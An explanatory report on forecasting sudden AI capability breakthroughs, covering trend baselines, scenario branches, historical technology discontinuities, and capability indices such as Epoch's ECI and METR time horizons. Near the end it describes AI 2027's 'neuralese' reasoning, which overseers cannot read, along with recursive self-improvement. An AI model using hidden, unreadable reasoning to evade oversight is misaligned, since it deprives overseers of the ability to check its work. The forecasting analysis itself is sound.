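# Naming sudden capability breakthroughs as separate branches in AI forecasts and scenario plans

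## Baselines, branches and sudden jumps

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from a trend. They measure how quickly computing power, investment or test scores have grown, assume that growth will continue at roughly the recent rate, and predict a future level or the date when a level will be reached. Governments and companies then base plans on this forecast, which is called the baseline projection, or baseline. Some forecasters and planners add a branch, a named alternative path that leaves the baseline at a stated event, such as the invention of a training method that lets AI systems learn from a hundredth of the data. A branch is usually written as a scenario, a coherent account of one possible future, which may or may not include a probability.

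The reason to add a separate branch is that a trend forecast can be the best single guess available and still leave out the breakthrough that would make it useless. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, an account of planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, which is usually true, but the method fails at the large shifts, when people need it most. In his example, the best-known American economic forecasters had done well for more than half of the period since 1970, which is presumably why people still relied on them. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that national output would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%.

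Much AI forecasting has the same property, and some forecasters acknowledge it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models did most of the drafting for the review, which the researchers checked and produced for the research organisation RAND. The researchers say their analysis largely assumes that current investment and improvement will persist, though at varying rates. The exception they specify is sustained stagnation, but they don't develop that scenario. For an upward break, they recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends.

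### Jumps, changes of slope and fast growth

A breakthrough matters to a forecast through its effect on a measured series, which can take several forms. The sharpest is a discontinuity, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the most usable definition: an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what extrapolation of past progress would predict. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years that progress at the old rate would have needed to produce the same improvement.

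Suppose a measure of AI ability has risen by one unit a year for twenty years and stands at 20, so everyone expects 21 next year. Instead, it reaches 33 and then goes back to rising by one unit a year. This is a discontinuity of twelve years, because the old trend would have reached 33 twelve years later. Now suppose the measure doesn't jump but rises by three units a year from year 20 onward. This is a change of slope, a lasting change in the rate of progress. The last column of the table adds a case of fast continuous growth, in which each year's gain is 50% larger than the previous year's.

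| Year | Old trend | Jump of twelve units | Rate triples | Gains grow by half each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 21 | 21 | 33 | 23 | 21.5 |
| 23 | 23 | 35 | 29 | 27.1 |
| 26 | 26 | 38 | 38 | 51.2 |
| 30 | 30 | 42 | 50 | 190 |

The jump stands out most in year 21, but the tripled rate catches up with it in year 26 and is well ahead by year 30. The series with growing gains is only half a unit off the old trend after one year, which most people would dismiss as noise, but it ends far above all the others. A planner who watches only for jumps can therefore miss the larger change. The jump does leave less time to prepare, because all of its surprise comes in a single year, whereas anyone measuring the other two series would have some warning.

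Fast continuous growth matters in AI because of the worry that AI systems will help build better AI systems, which will help build better ones still. AI Impacts notes that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, but that fast enough growth would look much like one to the people living through it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses "continuous" in a similar way. In a passage quoted in the essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, he expects merely very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by some years. The essay adds that progress would still count as continuous if the gap were rather short. Progress could therefore be continuous and still leave people no time to react.

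Whether a series has jumped also depends on choices the measurer makes. Someone who looked at the tripled-rate series only in years 20 and 30 would find a rise of thirty units where the trend implied ten, and might well report a jump of twenty years. Measuring jumps in years of ordinary progress makes straight and exponential trends comparable. If a measure normally doubles every year and one advance multiplies it by sixteen, the advance is equal to four years of ordinary progress, whatever the units. But AI Impacts acknowledges using judgment about how to extrapolate the past, and it excludes measures that start from zero. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which would count as an infinite number of years' progress despite being of no interest. AI Impacts' worked example is a 2007 discontinuity in computer chess, equal to a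 bit over five years of progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten much larger ones, each equal to more than a century.

### Three meanings of "baseline"

Forecasters use the word "baseline" for at least three different things, and the differences matter as soon as somebody adds a branch.

A baseline can mean the most likely path, the forecaster's best guess after considering everything that might happen, including breakthroughs. The strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener came close to this usage in an essay in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967). They described a "surprise-free" projection as "one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility". Such a projection may still be improbable, because it is only the least surprising of many specific futures. Wack, who borrowed the term, observed that the surprise-free scenario rarely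 comes to pass. He still included one in every package of scenarios because managers would reject them all if every one seemed alien.

A baseline can also mean the path that the world will follow if no breakthrough occurs. This is a conditional forecast, which assumes that a stated event does or does not happen. It doesn't estimate how likely that assumption is to hold, so a forecaster may think a breakthrough quite probable and still publish a good no-breakthrough baseline. An unconditional forecast instead weighs all the scenarios by their probabilities.

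Finally, a baseline can be a shared set of reference scenarios, which different organisations adopt so that they can compare their results. They need not consider any of the scenarios likely. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of public climate reports from 24 large Australian companies that lacked such a set. Their scenarios differed so widely in temperatures and reference data that investors could hardly compare the firms. The companies could also choose scenarios that made them look good. Kahn and Wiener also built a set of reference scenarios around their surprise-free projection, consisting of a "standard world" and several "canonical variations" on it. A modern planner would call these variations scenario variants, meaning versions of a scenario in which one capability or condition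 differs.

In many organisations, nobody has written the baseline down. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues call it the "ghost scenario", the set of assumptions about the future that senior people already hold. At Unum Limited, a British provider of employee benefits, planners found in 2025 that the executives' ghost scenario was mostly an extrapolation of current trends, with a moderate amount of disruption to employment from AI. An unwritten baseline like this does not show whether the executives raised their estimate of disruption a little to allow for a breakthrough or assumed there would be none, and calculations that add a separate breakthrough branch depend on which they did.

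### The arithmetic of a branch

Let Y be the quantity that the forecaster cares about, and let p be the probability that the world enters the branch. Write E[Y] for the expected value of Y, its average over all the possibilities weighted by their probabilities. Then

E[Y] = p E[Y | branch] + (1 − p) E[Y | no branch].

The vertical bar means "supposing that". The left side is the unconditional forecast, and each of the two terms on the right contains a conditional one. In a hypothetical case where p is 5% and Y is 10 without the breakthrough and 100 with it, the mean is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 5 + 9.5 = 14.5.

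No world in this example has the mean value of 14.5. A planner who builds for that figure builds nearly 50% more than the ordinary world needs, but only about a seventh of what the branch would need. The branch has a 5% probability and supplies about a third of the mean. The mean is also very sensitive to p, which nobody knows well, and each extra percentage point on p adds 0.9 to it.

The median changes much less than the mean. If outcomes without the breakthrough scatter around 10, and all outcomes in the branch lie far above them, the median of the whole mixture is the point below which 0.5/0.95, or 52.6%, of the no-breakthrough outcomes fall. If those outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, that point is about 10.1. Raising p from 5% to 20% nearly doubles the mean, to 28, but raises the median only to about 10.6. A forecaster who reports medians can therefore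 quadruple the probability they give a breakthrough without noticeably changing the published number.

Confusing the meanings of "baseline" can lead to errors in planning. Suppose a forecaster publishes a best guess of 14.5 that already includes the chance of a breakthrough. If a planner takes it for a no-breakthrough baseline and adds the branch, the result is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 14.5, or about 18.8, which counts the breakthrough twice. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the forecaster publishes 10 as the forecast without a breakthrough and the planner takes it for the overall forecast, the breakthrough isn't counted at all. Anyone who publishes a baseline can prevent both errors by stating whether it already includes the chance of a breakthrough.

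Keeping the parts separate also helps with decisions, which often depend on them rather than on the average. If a precaution costs 1 and would avert a loss of 50 in the branch, it is worth buying at p = 5%, because the expected loss averted is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The average of 14.5 can't show this, because it could equally have come from a world with no breakthrough in prospect and a somewhat steeper trend, where the same precaution would be a waste of money. These numbers are invented, but economists have been asked questions of this form in a real survey.

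### Scenarios without probabilities

The people who developed scenario planning mostly did not use p. Chermack and colleagues trace the practice to the 1950s, when the French government, RAND and the US military took it up. Kahn, who worked at RAND before moving to the Hudson Institute, is sometimes called a "father of scenario analysis", as Muehlhauser (2017) notes in a study of long-range forecasting. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Analysts who write one get a feeling for the branching points, where critical choices send events one way or another, and can then explore the branches. The text stresses that a scenario is not a predictive device. It also briefly acknowledges that scenarios may do little or nothing for possibilities they do not focus on.

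In October 1965, with Kahn present, a commission of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences argued about whether breakthroughs should be among the possibilities planners focus on, and Daedalus printed the discussion. Daniel Bell, the chairman, thought science fiction had led people to expect great technological breakthroughs all the time. He said breakthroughs were possible but were often the least predictable changes of all, and scientists had told him that even the transistor and the laser were not really predictable. He preferred to study the spread of things that already existed, such as college education. Ithiel de Sola Pool replied with expert predictions collected at RAND. The panels outside science had simply extended recent trends, while the science panel had predicted some startling developments, such as genetic control, that would probably reverse those trends. Bell's point is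 a reason not to put a date on a breakthrough, but it doesn't answer Pool's point that every other forecast implicitly assumes the breakthrough won't happen. A separate branch addresses both points fairly well because it names the breakthrough and traces its consequences without giving a date.

Shell took the method into business. In 1965 it introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and, according to Wack, assumed "more of the same". Longer-range studies then suggested that oil would soon shift from a buyers' to a sellers' market. Wack and his colleague Edward Newland began to write scenarios, but the early ones were disappointing. They combined obvious uncertainties, such as high or low growth, and top management could not act on them.

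The September 1972 scenarios were bolder. One family assumed a disruption of oil supply around 1975. A second assumed that enough energy would somehow be available, to show what that comfortable view required. One scenario in the second family needed three miracles at once, the first of them in exploration. Shell's staff gave a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province, but only a very small chance of finding them in all the provinces together. By 1973 the planners had moved the disruption from a branch into the baseline, their surprise-free scenario. They kept the old expectation as two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon.

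The oil shock came that autumn. Shell's scenario exercise is the most famous success in the field, but the evidence for it deserves some caution because the fullest account comes from the man who ran it. Even he reports that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the 1972 scenarios. Chermack and colleagues summarise a similar case at NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2006, its leaders rejected scenarios built partly on commercial spaceflight because many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, though the ideas in those scenarios later influenced the centre.

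Later practitioners kept Shell's attitude to prediction. Harvard Business Review (2013) wrote that scenario planning in Shell's style "has never really been about predicting the future", and Ramirez and colleagues give the Oxford school's rule as "plausible, not probable". The literature on "wild cards" is partly an exception because it puts likelihood back into the definition. The essay *Wild Cards* defines them as "low-probability, high-impact events that happen very quickly". A wild card is an event, whereas a branch is the whole path that follows from one. Because the event must happen very quickly, the definition also excludes a mere change in a trend's slope.

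Scenarios without probabilities cannot go into the mixture formula, so planners cannot use them to work out how much to spend on a precaution, but they can use them to check whether a plan would survive in each future. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing only that an event has a 20% chance gives decision-makers little idea whether anything they do would change it. They suggest using forecasts to structure scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on the odds.

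### Three terms from AI

Forecasters who name a sudden AI breakthrough as a separate branch need a data series in which it would be visible, and many now use the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For example, the evaluation organisation METR estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate, which Sarma and colleagues describe as above the exponential trend.

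Forecasters could give a breakthrough in continual learning its own branch. Continual learning is an AI system's ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skills while in use, as an employee does on the job. Language models have typically learned in training and then stayed fixed, apart from any notes or documents their users supply.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of improving AI systems, with little or no human labour. It could produce the feedback loop described above, and so any of several shapes on the graph. Sarma and colleagues regard the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the indicator most relevant to rapid gains and possible discontinuities. They propose that planners who assume a long wait for AGI should revise their assumptions if AI systems have substantially automated more than 50% of AI research, or if they can complete software projects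 of several weeks on their own. Each is a warning threshold, an observable level set in advance that shows the world may have entered a branch and calls for a stated action. The action here is only a reassessment, which takes little effort. However, the 50% threshold is usable only if somebody measures the share of research that AI performs, and the laboratories best placed to do so have competitive reasons to keep the figure to themselves.

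## How often technologies have jumped, and whether AI has

To estimate the probability of a breakthrough branch, a planner can start with how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts, a research group, collected such cases to judge whether AI was likely to progress abruptly. Katja Grace led the work with three colleagues, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario.

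### A search for jumps

The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, rather than choosing technologies at random. In 2015 they offered the public a bounty for suggestions. For each candidate they picked a measure, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and compiled its history. They then had to decide how fast the measure had been improving before each new record, and whether to treat that progress as linear, exponential or a series of periods with different rates.

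AI Impacts measured each jump as the number of years of progress it represented at the previous rate, minus the years since the last record. In its example, a measure that had been rising by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago and now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts called discontinuities of more than ten years substantial and those of at least a hundred years large. It called a jump robust if its researchers judged the old trend regular enough for the new point to lie clearly outside it.

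*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends. Of these, 20 had at least one substantial discontinuity, 15 had a large one, and 12 (32%) had one that was both large and robust. The paper traced the large, robust discontinuities to ten events.

Nuclear weapons produced one of the biggest jumps. The energy released per unit weight of explosive rose by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. However, AI Impacts found no clear progress in the energy that a given sum of money would buy, though the evidence on cost was weak. People could therefore reasonably have disagreed about whether a jump had occurred, depending on whether they cared about weight or cost.

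How large a technological jump appears depends on the growth curve assumed for earlier data, as the steamship *Great Eastern* shows. AI Impacts compared the ship's size with that of Royal Navy ships of the line because it lacked long-term data on ships in general. If naval ships were growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. If their growth was hyperbolic, with the growth rate itself rising, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure of size.

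In 1987, the compound YBa2Cu3O7 raised the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts, or carries electricity without resistance, by the equivalent of 140 years of progress. Around this discovery, the record also began rising faster, at 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. Book production in Western Europe also sped up after the printing press, with its doubling time falling from 104 years to 43. A scenario branch with a single leap followed by a return to the old rate would have misdescribed both cases.

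### What the selection does to the rate

The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities, and they describe the 32% as a loose upper bound, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that a technology will jump. If 200 comparable trends exist, AI Impacts found the 38 most promising, and none of the other 162 contains a large, robust jump, the true share would be 12 in 200, or 6%. Nobody knows how many comparable trends there are, so nobody can make this correction properly. A smaller bias works in the other direction, because the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest.

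Large discontinuities were also more common in some kinds of measure than in others. They appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its job. Six is a small sample, but the difference makes some sense. Somebody with enough money and a reason can build one enormous ship, whereas moving cargo more cheaply requires many things to improve together. AI planners mostly care about what systems can do for or to people, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to them.

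Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a discontinuity of more than ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition, where the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and set off the modern boom in deep learning. Despite its influence, AlexNet did not register as a jump of that size in the competition results, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with, which is very little to base a trend on.

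### The general index

For recent AI, the broadest series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. In the edition using data from 1 September 2026, the best score rises by about 6 points a year among conventional language models and 14 among reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning models began with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, with growth of about 8 points a year before then and 15 after.

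Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change was a jump or a bend. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each predicted the later part. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for conventional and reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for the reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the jump is not certain.

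Both parts can be measured in AI Impacts' units using Epoch's published trend lines. The table extends the old line at its fitted slope of 6.4 points a year and compares it with the reasoning line.

| Date | Old trend | Reasoning trend | Gap in points | Gap in years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| February 2025 | 135.6 | 143.8 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
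| September 2026 | 145.4 | 165.6 | 20.2 | 3.2 |

The jump from reasoning models equaled about nine months of progress, far less than the historical jumps. The faster rate of progress since then has added more than three times as much. Reasoning models therefore mainly changed the rate of progress, with a small jump at the start.

The change would also have been hard to see at the time. Epoch gives a range within which the next leading model should score 90% of the time. For mid-September 2024, the old trend puts that range at roughly 127 to 138, and o1-mini's score of 136.6 fell inside it. The first leading model to clearly leave the range was the full o1, which scored 142.7 that December. Even this makes the method look a little better than it would have been at the time, because Epoch fitted the old trend with hindsight, using models released up to February 2025.

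The acceleration may be less general than the index suggests. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, which makes it easy for developers to train models on them. The fourth, which Epoch built from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee.

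### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizons also show a change of slope, though its size is less certain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers fit a curve relating each AI system's chance of success on a task to how long the task takes humans. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, against about threefold before 2024, which is roughly twice as steep on a logarithmic scale. Its author expected the pace to drop back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration in METR's series, 40% starting in October 2024.

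These estimates become less useful as models approach the longest tasks in the test. By May 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. Models with horizons of 20 and 200 hours would have looked much the same, so the chart could not have shown a jump where planners would most have wanted to see one. Estimates near this limit also depend more on the statistical modelling. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that March, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

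METR responded by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new edition in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and wrote in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where the work needs judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The steady exponential growth on checkable tasks continues the existing trend, so it doesn't count as a new jump or bend.

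Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such charts mislead. He points to OpenAI's data on work inside the company, where the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If he is right, a planner concerned with the economy should expect breaks in METR's series to show up later and much smaller in real workplaces. But the data he cites also cover a short period, four months at one company.

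Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could support another reading of 2026, in which capabilities jumped once, at Mythos, and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI.) He argues that this reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, because they show continuing acceleration. METR put that acceleration at 1.9 times the earlier pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders could mistake a change in the rate of progress for a jump because companies release only some of their models.

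The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, keeps a comparable series for cyber security. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, reported results above that trend. This is evidence of an upward break, but a few points above the trend line fit a one-off step about as well as a steeper slope. Later models will show which it is, because their results will keep moving further above the old line only if the slope is steeper.

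### Single benchmarks that leapt

Scores on individual benchmarks have changed far more suddenly than any of these series. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar, game-like environments and work out what to do in them, which people can do with little trouble. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

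The September figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 99.9% for the same model. The foundation obtained that score with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a score that moves from 63 to 99 with a change of harness describes the whole system, not just the model. Anyone who compares 0.5% with 99.9% is therefore counting a better harness as part of the model's jump.

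GPT-6 Astra scored almost exactly what the trend predicted on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), even though the jump from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months looks like a breakthrough. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it an overall score of 166, and Epoch's trend line was at 165.3 on the day of its release. Claude Fable 5 was also close to trend, with an ECI score of 162.5 against a trend value of 162.0, despite a similar jump in mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that it scored 88% on the hardest tier, where Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026.

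A simple model of test-taking explains how both can be true. Epoch uses one of this kind to build its mathematics index. If a system has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

If ability rises in equal steps, so that θ − b goes from −5 to −3, −1, 1 and 3, the success rate goes from 0.7% to 4.7%, 27%, 73% and 95%. So even when ability rises steadily, scores on a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard will stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. An index that combines easy and hard tests smooths out these jumps.

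The ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this pattern well. Converting each score to log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), recovers θ − b in the model and gives about −5.3 in March, −0.8 in July and 0.5 in September. The log-odds rose by about 1.1 a month over the first interval and 1.0 over the second, which is close to a straight line. Three points are weak evidence, and the test's scoring does not match the formula exactly. But the benchmark had no history before March, so there was no earlier trend for the scores to break.

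Models' ability to work without writing out their reasoning is a better candidate for a jump. *Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast the time horizon of models that must answer straight away. Its median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, which would be around three years ahead of that forecast. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) The range is wide because Astra came close to the limit of what the tests can measure, though AISI's separate estimate, based on mathematics alone, was 30 minutes. If the result holds, Astra jumped several years ahead in this narrow ability while its general score was on trend.

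### When the metric makes the jump

Researchers had already debated such sudden leaps in 2022 and 2023, under the name "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined these as abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted them. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, but accuracy rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

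Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that the sharpness often came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten symbols long and gets credit only if every symbol is right. If the model has a probability p of getting each symbol right, independently, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the score rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, 35% and 90%. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, the improvement became much smoother. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the model rated the right option highest.

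This explains many apparent jumps, but it doesn't make them all harmless. A program that is 90% correct may be useless, and a cyber attack that fails at its last step has failed, so all-or-nothing scoring is appropriate in some fields. Partial scores are still worth watching for planners, because they may rise well before the all-or-nothing score does. The original claims were also about how performance changes with model size, not over time. A sharp rise with size becomes a sudden event only if developers move quickly from one size to the next.

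Time horizons can also make steady improvement look like a jump. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model improving at a constant rate would appear to leap as its horizon rose from 2 minutes to 30.

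### Breakthroughs that arrive gradually

Jumps may also appear in the causes of progress. One cause is better algorithms, which achieve the same performance with less computing. An earlier study estimated that they made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which innovations were responsible, Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), removed important ones from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost. The innovations they tested explained a gain of less than tenfold, and others they found in the literature explained less than another tenfold, leaving most of the estimated gain unexplained.

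The missing part depended largely on scale. The researchers trained models of increasing size using the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, while many other innovations gave about the same benefit at every size. By extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. That total relies on extrapolating well beyond the experiments, but it suggests that one breakthrough contributed more than all the small improvements combined.

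That breakthrough still did not have to show up as a jump. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in a small experiment, and that its advantage grows tenfold whenever computing grows 10,000-fold. If developers start at that small scale and quadruple their computing every year, the advantage grows by about 41% a year, which makes the trend steeper without a jump. If they discover the design when they already have 10,000 times as much computing, their first full-sized training run gets a twentyfold gain at once. The transformer dates from 2017, when training runs were far smaller than they are now. An equally good idea today could therefore produce a much more abrupt gain, and forecasters could not have predicted it from the ECI or AI Impacts' history.

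### The yearly chance of a jump

The trends AI Impacts studied averaged about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per trend per year, or one every thousand years. The way the trends were selected makes this rate too high for technology in general, while long early periods with poor data bias it downward. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts considers any particular large discontinuity quite unlikely by default. It finds the arguments that AGI would be an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

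But a threshold of a hundred years of progress, or even ten, is too high for AI planning. At the present rate, the ECI would rise about 140 points in ten years, while the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was about 40. A sudden jump of one or two years' progress would upset most plans, and AI Impacts did not count jumps that small.

AI's record is too short to supply the missing rate. The ECI's trend since GPT-4 covers about three and a half years and contains one clear break. If breaks happen at random at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly chance of a break runs from under 1% to about 80%. The one observed break was also mostly a change of slope. A planner can reasonably conclude that breaks of that size are not extremely rare, and that jumps worth decades of progress should get a very low probability unless there is a specific argument for them. The probability given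 to either kind of event covers every cause, so a branch named after one breakthrough, such as continual learning, should get only part of it.

When the rate is this uncertain, it is worth deciding in advance what would count as a break. Epoch's trend line predicts a leading score of about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176. A model above that range would be at least five months ahead of the trend, although about one leading model in twenty should land there by chance. A change in slope would take longer to notice. If progress doubled in speed tomorrow, the new trend line would take about half a year to rise above the range.

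## Two storylines built on an algorithmic breakthrough

A planner can use a forecast range like Epoch's to notice that the trend has broken, but not to identify the cause or what might happen next. Two storylines from 2025 try to describe both, and each depends on new algorithms. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a large company discovers them partway up the existing trend. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes expects a small group to find a new algorithm outside the trend, which would make the trend irrelevant.

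### The breakthroughs in AI 2027

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month from mid-2025. For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems speed up AI research enough that the team projected faster progress than those trends would give, and they warn that this part is much less predictable.

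The chapter "Algorithmic Breakthroughs" is set in March 2027. Thousands of copies of a model called Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two advances, and the company builds both into its next model, Agent-3.

One advance is "neuralese recurrence and memory", which lets a model reason without writing its reasoning down. An ordinary language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which holds the model's intermediate results. After the top layer, the model picks a token, which is a word or part of a word, and starts again at the bottom to produce the next one. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, but the upper layers' results can reach the lower layers only through the chosen token. If a line of reasoning has more consecutive steps than the model has layers, the model has to write some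 of it down.

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits, which is about the size of a single number in the residual stream. If the model instead passed the whole residual stream back to its early layers, and the stream consisted of 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, it would carry up to 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Kokotajlo and colleagues say only that the gain could exceed 1,000 times, and a model might not use all of this capacity. Agent-3 also stores its long-term memories as lists of numbers instead of text. People can no longer read its reasoning, so they have to ask the model for a summary or study its internal activity with limited tools.

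The team wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had not put neuralese into their leading models, although Meta researchers had tried it in a 2024 paper. They guessed that this was because neuralese makes training less efficient. Without it, a model can practise predicting every word of an existing sentence at once, because it already has the words that come before each one. With neuralese, it would need the output of each step before it could begin the next, which would leave much of the hardware idle. The team expected the tradeoff to be much more favourable by April 2027, because techniques would improve and a larger share of training would take place after this initial word-prediction stage.

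The other advance is iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers repeat two steps. They first amplify a model, M₀, by using far more computing on each problem than would be practical in normal use. They might let it think for longer or run many copies, and then keep only the best results. They then distil those results by training a new model, M₁, to reach them quickly and with less computing. M₁ becomes the starting point for the next round. DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at Go in this way, with a search through possible moves as the amplification step.

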